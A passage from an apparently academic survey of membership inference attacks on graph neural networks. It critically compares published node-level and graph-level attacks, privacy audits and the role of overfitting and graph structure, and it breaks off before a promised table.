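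Posteriors reveal at least as much as labels, since anyone who has the posteriors also has the labels. The Pubmed result therefore means that the older attacks made poor use of the posteriors. They query a node once or twice, while the label-only attack queries it many times under different conditions.

### Which neighbours go into the query

Olatunji and colleagues compared two situations in which the attacker has a graph but doesn't know which nodes the owner trained on. In one, the graph includes the links between members and non-members. In the other, those links are missing, so the neighbourhood in a query is exactly the one the model saw in training. They expected the attack to be easier without the links. On Cora and Citeseer it did about equally well with or without them, and on Flickr, a larger network, it did worse without the links. The average precision on Reddit, by far the densest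 graph in the study, was 0.81 against a GCN. Against GraphSAGE and GAT the attack was close to guessing on Pubmed, Flickr and Reddit.

He and colleagues tested whether an attacker should include a node's neighbours in the query. They trained GraphSAGE, GIN and GAT models on a quarter of the nodes in each of four graphs: Cora, Citeseer, a larger version of Cora, and a social network of users of the music service Last.fm. One attack queried each node alone, and another queried it with everything within two steps of it.

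The attack that queried the model with the node alone was more accurate in all twelve combinations of graph and model, even though the same GNNs classify nodes better when the query includes the neighbours. Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 80%, compared with 59% to 72% for the attack that included the neighbourhood. Both attacks identified a similar share of members, but the one with neighbours misclassified more non-members as members. A non-member's neighbourhood usually contains some members, and He and colleagues suggest that these make the model's output for the non-member resemble its output for members. An attack that used the posteriors from both queries did best in most cases. Against a GAT trained on Citeseer it reached 82.5%, compared with 79.8% for the node alone and 69.1% with neighbours.

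They then checked which nodes were easiest to identify, using GraphSAGE. On Cora, the attack on the node alone had an AUC of 0.85 for the quarter of nodes with the fewest neighbours and 0.78 for the quarter with the most. A node with many neighbours contributes a smaller share of its own embedding, which may make it harder to identify. Nodes in dense surroundings, where many of the possible edges exist, were easier to identify. On the larger version of Cora, the AUC rose from 0.80 in the sparsest surroundings to 0.87 in the densest. Feature similarity made the largest difference. On Citeseer, the attack with neighbours had an AUC of 0.66 for nodes that differed from their surroundings and 0.83 for nodes that closely resembled them.

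He and colleagues explain the effect of density by saying that a node in dense surroundings takes part in more rounds of aggregation. Another possible explanation is that some of the "dense" group are nodes with very few neighbours, since two nodes joined by one edge, with nothing else nearby, have the highest possible density. None of these comparisons holds the other properties fixed, so they don't show which property matters.

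### Separating the sample from the query

Khosla independently varied how the owner picks training nodes and which edges the attacker's query includes. Khosla treats a record as a node, with its features and class, together with its neighbourhood, which consists of the nodes within reach of the GNN's layers and their features. In the corresponding membership game, the attacker builds the neighbourhood from the part of the graph they know, so it may differ from the one the model trained on.

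The experiments used Cora, Pubmed and Chameleon, a network of Wikipedia articles. On average, 83% of a paper's neighbours in Cora share its class, compared with only 25% of an article's neighbours in Chameleon. Khosla trained GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models on 10% or 50% of the nodes, chosen either at random or by snowball sampling. The snowball sample began with ten nodes from each class and added at most three neighbours of each node at every step.

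Khosla trained the attack model on the true membership labels of 10% to 80% of the nodes, without using shadow models, and tested it on the rest. An ordinary attacker doesn't have these labels, so the results are weak evidence of how well a real attack would do. They do show how leakage changes from one condition to another, unaffected by the quality of shadow data.

Each trained model answered queries under three conditions:

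- **Split graph:** the query includes edges among members and edges among non-members, but none between the groups.
- **Full graph:** the query includes all edges.
- **No edges:** the query contains the node alone.

The table gives results for Cora with 10% of the nodes in training and an attacker who knows the membership of 10%. The first number in each cell is the train-test gap, as a percentage of training accuracy. The second is the membership advantage (TPR minus FPR).

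| Model and sample | Split graph | Full graph | No edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, random | 21 / 0.76 | 17 / 0.24 | 37 / 0.63 |
| GCN, snowball | 29 / 0.66 | 23 / 0.47 | 44 / 0.52 |
| GraphSAGE, random | 34 / 0.66 | 33 / 0.59 | 36 / 0.57 |
| GraphSAGE, snowball | 30 / 0.84 | 26 / 0.61 | 42 / 0.53 |
| GAT, random | 22 / 0.71 | 16 / 0.22 | 36 / 0.61 |
| GAT, snowball | 28 / 0.83 | 20 / 0.44 | 35 / 0.42 |

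Within each row, the three columns use the same weights and members and differ only in the query. For a GCN trained on a random sample, adding the edges between members and non-members to the query cuts the advantage from 0.76 to 0.24. The model's accuracy rises slightly on non-members, which gain neighbours it trained on, and falls on members, which gain neighbours it never saw. GraphSAGE is less sensitive to the change. Khosla attributes this to GraphSAGE processing a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours, while GCN and GAT blend them.

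The split graph gives the highest advantage in every row, but an attacker could rarely produce it without already knowing who the members are.

With a 10% random sample, the number of edges a node has in the split graph is also a simpler clue to membership. Members keep few of their edges, because about nine in ten of their neighbours are outside the sample, and the training graphs from Cora had an average of 0.32 edges per node. Non-members keep about nine in ten of their edges, or roughly 3.5 each. A model's answers for nearly isolated nodes may well differ from its answers for well-connected ones, whether or not it trained on them.

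This clue disappears when half the nodes are in training, since both groups then keep about half their edges. The GCN's advantage on the split graph is then only 0.27. The missing clue can't explain the whole drop, because the advantage for queries without edges, which never contain the clue, fell about as much, from 0.63 to 0.24. A model trained on five times as many nodes also seems to retain less about each one.

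The table also helps to explain the result of He and colleagues. They split their nodes at random, and their neighbourhoods mixed members with non-members, as the full graph does. Under those conditions, Khosla also finds that querying the node alone works far better against GCN and GAT. With a snowball sample, the two kinds of query work about equally well against these models, and querying with the full graph works better against GraphSAGE. Whether leaving out the neighbours helps therefore depends on how the owner collected the data, which an attacker may not know.

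Snowball samples usually leaked more than random ones. With the full graph, the advantage against GCN and GAT roughly doubled. On Pubmed, where all attacks were weak, the snowball sample still gave a consistently higher advantage. Khosla attributes this to snowball samples staying within a few regions of the graph, so the model trains repeatedly on similar neighbourhoods and behaves differently elsewhere. The GCN on Cora's split graph was an exception, with 0.66 for the snowball sample and 0.76 for the random one.

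### Exchangeability and privacy audits

Attacks are also a tool for auditing. Suppose an owner says that a model satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε. The guarantee covers every outcome, including an accusation against a record, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR

If an attack labels 40% of members and 10% of non-members as members, e^ε must be at least 4, so ε must be at least about 1.4. An auditor who measures those rates on a model that supposedly has an ε of 1 has found a mistake.

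The inequality compares the same record in training and out of it, but auditors usually measure the false positive rate on other records, the non-members. This is valid if the records are exchangeable, meaning that swapping a member with a non-member leaves the probability of the whole data set unchanged. For example, two photographs drawn at random from the same collection are exchangeable.

Nodes with neighbourhoods are generally not exchangeable. For example, if a links to b, b links to c, and the owner trains on a and b, then b's record lists a as its only neighbour. Swapping a and c makes c the member instead of a, so b's only neighbour in the training graph is now c, but b's record still lists a. No training set without a could produce that record, so the swapped data has probability zero, whereas the original data had positive probability.

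Khosla proves that exchangeability can fail in inductive training, for both random and snowball samples. It holds if the model trains on the whole graph and the owner picks the labelled nodes at random, since the choice has no effect on any node's neighbourhood. With snowball sampling, it fails even when the model trains on the whole graph, because whether a node enters the sample depends on which nodes entered before it.

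An attack can therefore succeed without using the model. Suppose that 30% of the members of a snowball sample have ten or more neighbours, but only 10% of the non-members do. An attacker who labels every node with ten or more neighbours a member has a TPR of 0.3 and an FPR of 0.1. The auditor's formula then gives an ε of at least 1.1, even if the model's output is pure noise and its true ε is 0.

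An attacker who knows some of the other members can sometimes infer a node's membership with certainty. In contact tracing, for example, an attacker might know that a patient is in the sample, was not one of the starting cases and has only one contact in the network. That contact must also be in the sample, because the tracers could only have reached the patient through them. Khosla concludes that membership advantage on graphs is not in general a lower bound on ε, and argues for privacy definitions that account for how the owner built the training graph. Bayesian Membership Privacy, which gives each node its own prior, is an attempt at such a definition.

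Some audits remain possible despite the theorem. An auditor can follow the definition literally by training many models on a graph with one chosen node and many on the same graph without it, then sending both groups the same queries. This comparison needs no stand-in for the member, so it doesn't depend on exchangeability. If the owner's guarantee covers the removal of a whole node with its edges, the inequality holds again. The method requires a great deal of training, and its result applies only to the nodes the auditor picked.

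### What the train-test gap predicts

Most early papers attributed leakage to the gap between training and test accuracy, and some evidence supports them. He and colleagues found that this gap correlated strongly with the accuracy of their attacks. For GraphSAGE queried with neighbours, the attack was 64% accurate on the Last.fm network, where the gap was 16 points, and 70% accurate on Citeseer, where the gap was 26 points.

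In other experiments, more overfitting did not consistently make attacks more accurate. When Duddu and colleagues increased the number of layers in a GCN from two to six, training accuracy stayed the same and test accuracy fell, but their attack became 8% less accurate. Each layer averages over more nodes, and after several layers the embeddings of different nodes look much alike. Conti and colleagues compared models trained to overfit with models trained not to. Their label-only attack did slightly better against the overfitted GCN on the DBLP citation graph and slightly worse on the version of Cora they used.

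Olatunji and colleagues deliberately overfitted models on Flickr and found that the attack performed worse against all of them except GAT. The overfitted GCN classified 70% of the training nodes correctly and 13% of the test nodes, yet the attack's precision was only 0.63, with a recall of 0.70. They found that the attack did worse because the model gave most nodes, including non-members it misclassified, a top probability above 0.8.

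The attack model of Olatunji and colleagues receives only the posterior, so without the true class it can't tell a confident wrong prediction from a confident right one. An attacker who knows the true class can label as a member every node that the target model classifies correctly. Against the same GCN, this rule would have a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.13, which on a balanced test set means a precision of 0.84 at the same recall. Against the overfitted GraphSAGE, with 90% training accuracy and 24% test accuracy, it would have a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.90, whereas the attack of Olatunji and colleagues had 0.57 and 0.50. The Flickr experiment therefore shows that overfitting can defeat one type of attack, but not that overfitted GNNs are safe or even that they leak less.

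An attacker who knows the nodes' classes can label every correctly classified node as a member. The advantage of this rule is exactly training accuracy minus test accuracy, so that gap is a lower bound on the best advantage such an attacker can achieve. Khosla's attack model receives the loss as well as the posterior, and its results on Cora are consistent with this bound. With half the nodes in training and the full graph in the query, the GCN's accuracy was 95% on members and 87% on non-members, a difference of 0.08, and the measured advantage was also 0.08.

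The gap does not determine how far the advantage rises above the floor. In all six rows of the table, removing every edge from the query widened the gap compared with the split graph but lowered the advantage. The GCN trained on a random sample had a gap of about 20% on the split graph with either 10% or 50% of Cora in training, but its advantage was 0.76 with 10% and 0.27 with 50%. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a node classifier is private, although a large one is good evidence that it isn't.

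### Shadow data from elsewhere, and pre-training

Nearly all these attacks assume that the attacker can get shadow data similar to the target's. *An Out-Of-Distribution Membership Inference Attack Approach for Cross-Domain Graph Attacks*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues, drops this assumption. Its method, GOOD-MIA, makes several altered copies of the shadow graph by masking features and deleting edges. It trains the shadow GNN on all the copies, with one penalty if the best weights would differ between copies and another to discourage embeddings from keeping details that don't help with classification. It then trains the attack model with a penalty on differences in its loss between copies. The hope is that signs of membership shared by all the copies will also reveal membership in a graph from a different domain.

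Wang and colleagues compared GOOD-MIA with the attack of Olatunji and colleagues. On citation graphs to which they had added misleading features, GOOD-MIA raised accuracy against a GCN from 67% to 74% on Cora, 79% to 84% on Citeseer and 51% to 54% on Pubmed. They also tested both attacks on real social networks. When they attacked a model of one language community on the streaming site Twitch with shadow data from six others, accuracy rose from 50–61% to 57–65%. On Facebook networks from different American universities, it rose from 52–55% to 57–60%.

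The method seems fragile. With any one of its three penalties removed, it did at least 8 points worse than the older attack on Citeseer. On Cora, its accuracy against a GCN ranged from 61% to 74%, depending on a setting that balances the two penalties on the shadow model. The main results give the highest of these figures, but an attacker would not know which value to choose because they can't measure accuracy on the target.

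It's also unclear how often the problem arises. He and colleagues attacked a model trained on Cora slightly more accurately with shadow data from Citeseer (77.5%) than with data from Cora itself (76.7%), without any special method. For each of their four citation graphs, Conti and colleagues got their best result with shadow data from one of the other three. Transfer was harder between unlike graphs, and accuracy on the larger version of Cora fell from 77% to 71% when He and colleagues used the Last.fm network to attack it. GOOD-MIA would matter most for attacks on social networks, where the plain method is close to guessing, but it still gets about two nodes in five wrong there.

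*Prompt-based Unifying Inference Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Wei, Fu et al., 2024) describes ProIA, an attack that borrows the idea of prompting from language models. An encoder first learns the structure of a graph through pre-training, which means training on a general task before the one of interest. The encoder then supplies extra features, called a prompt, that go into the queries. The attack model splits the target's responses into several channels to try to isolate the information relevant to membership.

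The table shows accuracy with an ordinary shadow-model attack and with ProIA.

| Target model | Cora | Facebook | Last.fm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 82% → 90% | 59% → 63% | 62% → 70% |
| GAT | 86% → 98% | 61% → 61% | 65% → 66% |
| GraphSAGE | 74% → 91% | 60% → 53% | 62% → 80% |

The gains are large on Cora but uneven on the other graphs, and the method makes results worse against GraphSAGE on Facebook. Most of the benefit against a GCN comes from the pre-training. Without the channels, accuracy is within a point of the full method on all three graphs.

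Wei and colleagues also report that ProIA increases the target's overfitting. Queries alone can't do that, because they don't change the weights. In some of the experiments, features from the pre-trained encoder are used to train the target. Those results apply to an attacker who can influence how the model is built, for example by publishing an encoder that the owner then adopts. That threat is plausible, but it assumes much more than the ability to send queries.

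### Whether graph structure is the cause

Olatunji and colleagues concluded that structure contributes more to leakage in GNNs than overfitting does. "Structure" can mean the edges in the query, the neighbourhoods that members share during training, or how the owner drew the sample, and the evidence for each is quite different.

A query with more edges usually does not reveal more about a node's membership. Adding a node's real neighbourhood made the attacks of He and colleagues less accurate in every case, and adding all edges reduced the attack's advantage in most of Khosla's comparisons with the split graph. Edges help the attacker when they match the training graph, so the Bayes-optimal attack has to estimate the neighbours' membership.

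The evidence for the role of shared neighbourhoods is stronger. During message passing, linked nodes draw on the same features, so their posteriors become similar. Olatunji and colleagues found on Flickr that their attack tended to classify a node and its neighbours the same way, although the attack model had no access to the edges. In the label-only attack on a GCN, the most influential clue was whether the prediction stayed correct after the attacker removed all the node's own features but kept its edges, which meant the prediction could only come from the neighbours. The attack on GraphSAGE weakened when Olatunji and colleagues had it sample fewer neighbours in training.

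Yet giving neighbours similar verdicts helps an attack only if members tend to be next to other members. Against GraphSAGE on Flickr, the attack often identified a member correctly and then wrongly labelled its neighbours as members too. Leakage also doesn't require shared neighbourhoods. The Citeseer training graphs of Olatunji and colleagues had an average of 0.41 neighbours per node, so at least 59% of the nodes had none, and a GNN treats a node without neighbours much as an ordinary neural network would. Citeseer was still the easiest of the three citation graphs to attack. Their explanation, which amounts to overfitting, is that its nodes have the most features and so give the model more weights to memorise with.

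Biased sampling clearly affects measured leakage, partly for reasons unrelated to what the model memorised. Khosla's snowball samples are one example. Conti and colleagues provide another by comparing ways of choosing nodes by class. Their attack on a GAT trained on DBLP was 59% accurate when both training and test nodes were balanced across classes, and 66% accurate when only the training nodes were balanced, although the gap between training and test accuracy was smaller. With unequal sampling, a node from a rare class is more likely to be a member, and the attack model can learn this from the class alone. According to Conti and colleagues, Olatunji and colleagues sampled nodes this way, so some of the leakage that Olatunji's group attributed to structure may come from the choice of test nodes.

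A direct test would train an ordinary neural network on the features of the same nodes, attack it in the same way and compare the results. He and colleagues trained such a network, but used it only to compare classification accuracy. The nearest substitute is evidence from records with no edges between them, such as whole graphs, where overfitting is the main factor.

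## Experiments on whole graphs

In these experiments the target model is a graph classifier. The attacker has one complete graph, such as the structure of a protein, and tries to find out whether the model was trained on it. The attacker submits the whole graph and doesn't have to decide which neighbours to include in the query. These experiments can also compare a GNN with an ordinary neural network that receives the same node features without the edges, which the node studies did not do.

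### Two attacks on seven collections

Wu and colleagues made that comparison in the first study of graph membership, using seven datasets. DD and PROTEIN_full contain proteins labeled as enzymes or non-enzymes, and ENZYMES contains enzymes of six types. NCI contains chemical compounds, and OGBG-PPA contains networks of associated proteins. CIFAR10 and MNIST are image datasets, which they converted to graphs. They split each dataset in half, with one half for the target model and the other for the attacker's shadow model, and ran every experiment 15 times.

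Most of the target models had two layers. Besides GCN, GIN, GAT and GraphSAGE, Wu and colleagues used GateGCN, which learns how much each edge should contribute. For comparison, they trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which updates each node's vector without using its neighbours.

Their trained attack follows the usual shadow-model procedure, with one addition for attackers whose shadow data come from another domain. One attack model can't accept both the six probabilities from a six-class model and the two from a two-class model, so the attacker keeps only the largest few probabilities of the longer posterior. With this change, most attacks that used a different kind of GNN or different data from the target's lost less than 0.1 in F1 score.

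The threshold attack labels a graph a member if the model's loss on it is low. The loss depends on the true class, which Wu and colleagues assume the attacker doesn't know, so they use the predicted class instead. The substitute loss is minus the logarithm of the largest probability, so it measures only how confident the model is. If the model gives a non-member a probability of 0.95 for the wrong class and 0.05 for the right one, the true loss is 3.0 but the substitute is 0.05, and the graph looks like a member. This attack had the higher score in most settings, but it did badly with shadow data from another domain.

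### GNNs against a network without edges

The most striking result was on the DD dataset, where the trained attack had an F1 score of 0.885 against GateGCN and 0.552 against the MLP. Wu and colleagues concluded that some GNNs are more vulnerable than models that ignore edges.

The table compares GateGCN with the MLP on the five collections where they tested both. The last column adds the rule already described for nodes, which needs the true class and accuses every correctly classified graph. On a test with equal numbers of members and non-members, this rule has an F1 score of

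2 × training accuracy / (1 + training accuracy + test accuracy)

| Collection and model | Training / test accuracy | Trained attack | Threshold attack | Correct-class rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD, GateGCN | 1.00 / 0.63 | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.760 |
| DD, MLP | 0.78 / 0.65 | 0.552 | 0.533 | 0.642 |
| PROTEIN_full, GateGCN | 0.99 / 0.71 | 0.595 | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| PROTEIN_full, MLP | 0.99 / 0.66 | 0.642 | 0.701 | 0.747 |
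| ENZYMES, GateGCN | 1.00 / 0.55 | 0.782 | 0.848 | 0.784 |
| ENZYMES, MLP | 1.00 / 0.38 | 0.707 | 0.807 | 0.840 |
| CIFAR10, GateGCN | 1.00 / 0.48 | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.808 |
| CIFAR10, MLP | 1.00 / 0.35 | 0.721 | 0.661 | 0.850 |
| MNIST, GateGCN | 1.00 / 0.92 | 0.625 | 0.712 | 0.685 |
| MNIST, MLP | 1.00 / 0.86 | 0.612 | 0.671 | 0.700 |

The two DD models differ in how much they overfit as well as in their use of edges. GateGCN fitted every training graph and had a train-test gap of 37 points, while the MLP fitted only 78% of them and had a gap of 13. An attack should do better against the more overfitted model whatever its architecture, so comparing these two can't show that the edges caused the leak. On PROTEIN_full, the MLP had the larger gap and also leaked more.

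Some pairs of models have nearly the same gap, so comparing them is fairer. On PROTEIN_full, GAT and the MLP both had a gap of 34 points, and the trained attack scored 0.630 against GAT and 0.642 against the MLP, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. On CIFAR10, GCN had a gap of 63 points and the MLP 65, and the attack scored 0.754 against GCN and 0.721 against the MLP. That difference is probably real, since scores there varied by only about 0.01 between runs, but it is a tenth of the difference on DD.

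The best evidence that edges matter comes from ENZYMES, CIFAR10 and MNIST, where both attacks did better against GateGCN although the MLP was more overfitted. Most of that advantage disappears if the attacker knows the true class. The best of the three attacks on each model scores 0.848 against GateGCN and 0.840 against the MLP on ENZYMES, 0.860 and 0.850 on CIFAR10, and 0.712 and 0.700 on MNIST. On PROTEIN_full, the best attack does better against the MLP by a similar margin. Only DD still shows a large difference, and there the MLP had barely overfitted. The GNN's posteriors may make membership easier to infer for an attacker without labels, but these experiments give little reason to think a GNN leaks more overall than an equally overfitted network without edges.

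The two picture collections also allow a rough comparison with attacks on image classifiers. Wu and colleagues divided each picture into superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and used these as the nodes, which loses a lot of detail. The GNNs classified only 32% to 49% of new CIFAR10 pictures correctly, whereas ordinary image classifiers get well over 90% right. The high attack scores on CIFAR10 therefore come from models that memorised their training pictures but generalised poorly, much like the weak CIFAR-100 network that Shokri and colleagues attacked. On MNIST, where the gaps were 8 to 23 points, the trained attack scored above 0.7 against only one of the five GNNs.

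### Scores close to guessing

An attack that labels every graph a member has an F1 score of 2π / (1 + π), where π is the share of test graphs that are members. The score is 0.667 on a balanced test, 0.71 when 55% of the graphs are members, and 0.89 when 80% are. Wu and colleagues do not state this share for their test graphs.

The results for GIN suggest that the test was balanced. The threshold attack scored 0.665 against GIN on PROTEIN_full, 0.673 on DD, 0.668 on ENZYMES and 0.674 on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 0.005 or less. If the attack had picked up a real signal, its scores would vary from one trained model to the next, as the other results do. On a balanced test, an attacker gets scores this stable and this close to 0.667 by setting the threshold so low that almost every graph is classified as a member.

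If the test was balanced, the trained attack had a lower F1 score than labelling every graph a member would give in 10 of its 24 tests against GNNs. Some of those attacks may still have detected membership, since an attack that flags few graphs but is usually right about them also has a low F1 score.

Wu and colleagues also describe GIN as more robust than the other GNNs. Their trained attack did score only 0.547 to 0.600 against it on every collection where they tried it. But on most of those collections GIN was as overfitted as the rest. On CIFAR10 it correctly classified 98% of its training pictures and 32% of new ones, so the correct-class rule would score 0.85 against it, compared with 0.60 for the trained attack. GIN adds up the embeddings of a node's neighbours instead of averaging them, and the resulting large numbers may make it confident about almost every graph. That would hide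 members from an attacker who sees only confidence, but not from one who also knows the true class.

### Overfitting and the properties of the graphs

Researchers disagree about how much the train-test gap matters for attacks on node classifiers. For graph classifiers, Wu and colleagues concluded that it matters more than any property of the graphs. They based this mainly on two rank correlations for GCNs on PROTEIN_full. A rank correlation is 1 if two quantities always rise together and 0 if they are unrelated. The attack's F1 score had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the gap and −0.02 with the density of the graphs.

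The result for the gap is convincing within this one collection and design. The result for density is weaker evidence, because training sets drawn from the same collection of proteins probably have similar average densities. If density hardly varies, it can't show much correlation with anything, even if it matters.

The gap is a poor predictor of the attack's success across collections. In the published figures for two-layer GCNs on five collections, the rank correlation between the gap and the trained attack's F1 score is only 0.2. The attack scored 0.759 on MNIST, where the gap was 20 points, and 0.754 on CIFAR10, where it was 63. The score also varies with the model's architecture. On DD, the trained attack scored 0.885 against GateGCN, 0.733 against GCN and 0.597 against GIN, although their gaps were all between 37 and 39 points.

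Wu and colleagues also varied the depth of a GNN on OGBG-PPA from 12 to 28 layers. The deepest model had the smallest gap, 41 points, and the lowest attack score, 0.826. The other five had gaps of 48 to 51 points and scores of 0.838 to 0.864, in no consistent order.

Deliberately changing the amount of overfitting is a better test than a correlation. *Rethinking the impact of noisy labels in graph classification* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) did this by giving some training graphs the wrong label. A model can fit a wrong label only by memorising the graph, so more wrong labels should mean more memorisation. On MUTAG, a collection of 188 compounds, the generalisation gap widened as the share of wrong labels rose, and attacks on the model's outputs identified members more accurately. The attack that used the loss did better than the one that checked only whether the prediction was correct.

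Label noise had a different effect on NCI1, which has 4,110 compounds. With the network and the length of training unchanged, the model failed to fit the wrong labels, and at a noise rate of 30% the gap between its training and test loss was smaller than with clean labels. Label noise therefore doesn't always increase overfitting, but it did where the model had enough capacity to memorise the dataset, which is easier when the dataset is small, as most of the protein datasets in these studies are.

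### Attacks that use the true class

An attacker who holds a graph will often know its class too. For example, a rival company with a candidate compound may have tested its toxicity. *Membership Inference Attacks Against the Graph Classification* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes two attacks that use the class. The first gives an attack model the true class along with the target model's posterior. The second sets a separate threshold for each class on modified prediction entropy, a score that is low when the target model gives a high probability to the true class and high when it is confident in a wrong one.

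Dai and Lu (2025), in *Graph-Level Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Graph Neural Networks*, study an attacker who knows a graph's true class but sees only the model's predicted label, not its probabilities. Their attack, GLO-MIA, is based on the idea that a model's prediction should be less likely to change under perturbation for a graph it trained on.

1. The attacker trains a shadow model with the same architecture as the target, on data from the same domain.
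2. For each graph, the attacker makes 1,000 altered copies. Each copy has a random amount added to or subtracted from every non-zero node feature, while the zeros and the edges stay as they were.
3. The attacker asks the model to classify the original and all the copies. The graph's robustness score is the share of copies that keep the true class, or 0 if the model misclassifies the original.
4. Using the shadow model, the attacker gradually increases the size of the changes and finds the threshold that best separates members from non-members at each size. When the separation starts to get worse, the attacker stops and keeps the last good setting.
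5. The attacker computes the score of the candidate graph on the target model and labels the graph a member if the score is above the threshold.

If the model still classifies 940 of a graph's 1,000 altered copies correctly, the graph's score is 0.94. The attack's success depends heavily on the size of the changes. On ENZYMES, very small changes left almost all predictions the same, so the attack did no better than the correct-class rule. Very large changes made the model misclassify members and non-members alike, and the attack did worse than the rule.

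Dai and Lu tested GLO-MIA on DD, ENZYMES and PROTEIN_full with training and test sets of equal size, so its accuracy can be compared directly with that of the correct-class rule, which is 0.5 plus half the train-test gap. The table gives their results for two of the four GNNs. They also re-ran Wu and colleagues' cross-entropy threshold attack and Yang and colleagues' modified-entropy attack.

| Collection and model | Accuracy, correct-class rule | Accuracy, GLO-MIA | AUC, GLO-MIA | AUC, cross-entropy | AUC, modified entropy |
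|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DD, GraphSAGE | 0.682 | 0.738 | 0.746 | 0.682 | 0.785 |
| DD, GIN | 0.688 | 0.713 | 0.736 | 0.629 | 0.751 |
| ENZYMES, GraphSAGE | 0.740 | 0.825 | 0.845 | 0.725 | 0.844 |
| ENZYMES, GIN | 0.773 | 0.786 | 0.832 | 0.701 | 0.834 |
| PROTEIN_full, GraphSAGE | 0.646 | 0.670 | 0.677 | 0.540 | 0.656 |
| PROTEIN_full, GIN | 0.670 | 0.697 | 0.697 | 0.548 | 0.672 |

GLO-MIA's highest accuracy was 0.825, against GraphSAGE on ENZYMES, but the correct-class rule already reaches 0.740 there with a single query. Across all twelve combinations of collection and model, GLO-MIA improved on the rule by 1.3 to 8.5 points, and by about 4 on average. Most of its success therefore comes from overfitting that anyone with the true labels could exploit. To get this improvement, GLO-MIA also sends the model up to 1,000 nearly identical copies of one graph, which a prediction service might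 notice, although Dai and Lu found that the attack still worked with only one to ten.

Dai and Lu also suggest that GIN is more robust than the other GNNs. Their figures don't really support this, because GIN was the easiest of the four to attack on PROTEIN_full. In all three collections, the correct-class rule also did better against GIN than against any other model.

The last two columns show how much an attacker gains by knowing the true class. With two classes, cross-entropy and modified entropy rank graphs in the same order if both use the true class, because each then depends only on the probability of that class. DD and PROTEIN_full have two classes, yet modified entropy had an AUC 6 to 13 points higher for all four GNNs. This is probably because the cross-entropy attack used the predicted class, following Wu and colleagues' design. That attack's weak results are therefore little evidence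 of how much a graph classifier leaks to an attacker who knows the labels.

Unlike LiRA, these attacks don't calibrate their scores for each graph, so the results above may underestimate the risk. The results also don't show how well the attacks work at low false positive rates, partly because the collections are so small. ENZYMES has 600 graphs, and if the target and the shadow model each get half, with equal training and test sets, only 150 non-members are left to test on, too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

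### How a graph embedding could reveal membership

A graph classifier computes the graph embedding one step before the posterior. Its last layer usually computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the embedding's entries, then turns the scores into probabilities. An attacker who has both the embedding and the last layer can therefore compute the posterior and run any of the attacks above, but one who has only the embedding must find another sign of membership.

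One such sign could come from how training moves embeddings. Suppose the embedding has two entries, and the last layer uses the first as the score for class A and the second as the score for class B. To reduce the loss on a training graph of class A, training has to raise the first entry relative to the second. It continues to do this after the model classifies the graph correctly, because a more confident correct answer has a lower loss. Training graphs of class A might end up at (5, 0) and (5, 1), while a new graph of the same class, which was not used in training, ends up at (3, 2). The model classifies all three correctly.

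An attacker could detect the difference by measuring each graph's distance from the centre of the two training graphs, (5, 0.5). The training graphs are each 0.5 away, and the new graph is 2.5 away. In practice the attacker would collect embeddings of graphs whose class is known, average them to estimate each class centre, and label a candidate a member if it lies close enough to the centre of its class. A more general method is to train a classifier on the embeddings, which could also detect patterns that distances don't capture.

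Tight clusters alone don't distinguish members from non-members, because if a model generalises well, new graphs land as close to their cluster's centre as training graphs do. Li and colleagues use this idea as a defence. They add a training objective that pulls graphs of the same class together, and argue that this makes the embeddings of training and test graphs more similar. An unusual graph may also lie far from its centre even though the model trained on it. A single loss threshold has the same problem, because some records are harder to fit than others.

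It's unclear whether an attacker with the embedding can do better than one with the posterior, because the argument that the loss is sufficient is disputed. An attacker who has the embedding but not the last layer or the true class may well do worse.

### Why shadow embeddings don't match

Shadow models work for posteriors because each probability refers to the same class in the shadow model and in the target. The entries of an embedding have no fixed order. Suppose we swap the two embedding entries of the model in the example and swap the last layer's weights to match. The posteriors stay the same for every graph, but the training graphs of class A are now at (0, 5) and (1, 5).

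An attacker who used this second model as a shadow model might learn that members of class A have a second entry above 4. That rule would miss all the members in the original target, where they are at (5, 0) and (5, 1). If no non-linear step separates the last weight matrix from the classifier, training can also produce a rotated embedding, with a last layer rotated to match.

Cretu, de Montjoye and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Effect of Misalignment on Membership Privacy in the White-box Setting*, studied this problem in ordinary neural networks and image classifiers. They found that shadow models learn features similar to the target's but store them in different positions, mainly because training starts from different random weights. A shadow model that started from the target's initial weights was much more similar to it internally, even when it trained on different data in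 a different order. The mismatch in positions greatly weakened attacks that used internal activations, such as embeddings, but weakened attacks that used gradients only in some cases.

One way to avoid the mismatch is to train the attack on the target's own embeddings, which an attacker who already knows some members and non-members can do without a shadow model. An auditor working for the owner would have this knowledge, but an outsider usually wouldn't, although the clustering attack of Duddu and colleagues needed only a few known nodes.

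Another way is to use only quantities that don't depend on the order or direction of the entries. In the example, the distances to the class centre are 0.5 and 2.5 in both models. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, is also unaffected. Distances still depend on the overall scale of the embeddings, so an attacker should divide them by a typical distance in the same model. This method discards any signal that lies in particular entries.

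Cretu and colleagues also tested re-alignment, which rearranges a shadow model's neurons to match the target's without changing what the shadow model computes. It made attacks on activations much stronger and never made an attack weaker. For attacks that combined all the available signals on CIFAR-10, it raised the true positive rate by 4.5% at a false positive rate of 1%. Many owners publish models without the final layer to share embeddings, and Cretu and colleagues conclude that these models are more vulnerable than people had thought. Their methods compare the models' internals, though, and an attacker who sees only a graph classifier's embeddings does not have its weights. Such an attacker could perhaps submit the same graphs to both models and match the embedding entries that rise and fall together.

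If the target's weights are public, the attacker can also start the shadow model from them. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Multi-domain Graph Pre-trained Model under Membership Inference Attacks*, did this against GNNs that output node embeddings and have no classes. Their attack was noticeably weaker when they trained the shadow model from scratch.

### Evidence from nodes and images

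Luo and colleagues tested all three kinds of signal, although on nodes and not on whole graphs. They first plotted the embeddings of members and non-members on Cora for two models, MDGPT and SAMGPT, and found no clear separation between the groups. MDGPT was trained to predict edges, and SAMGPT was trained by contrastive learning, which makes the embeddings of altered copies of a node similar to one another and different from those of other nodes. The table gives the accuracy of three attacks on both models.

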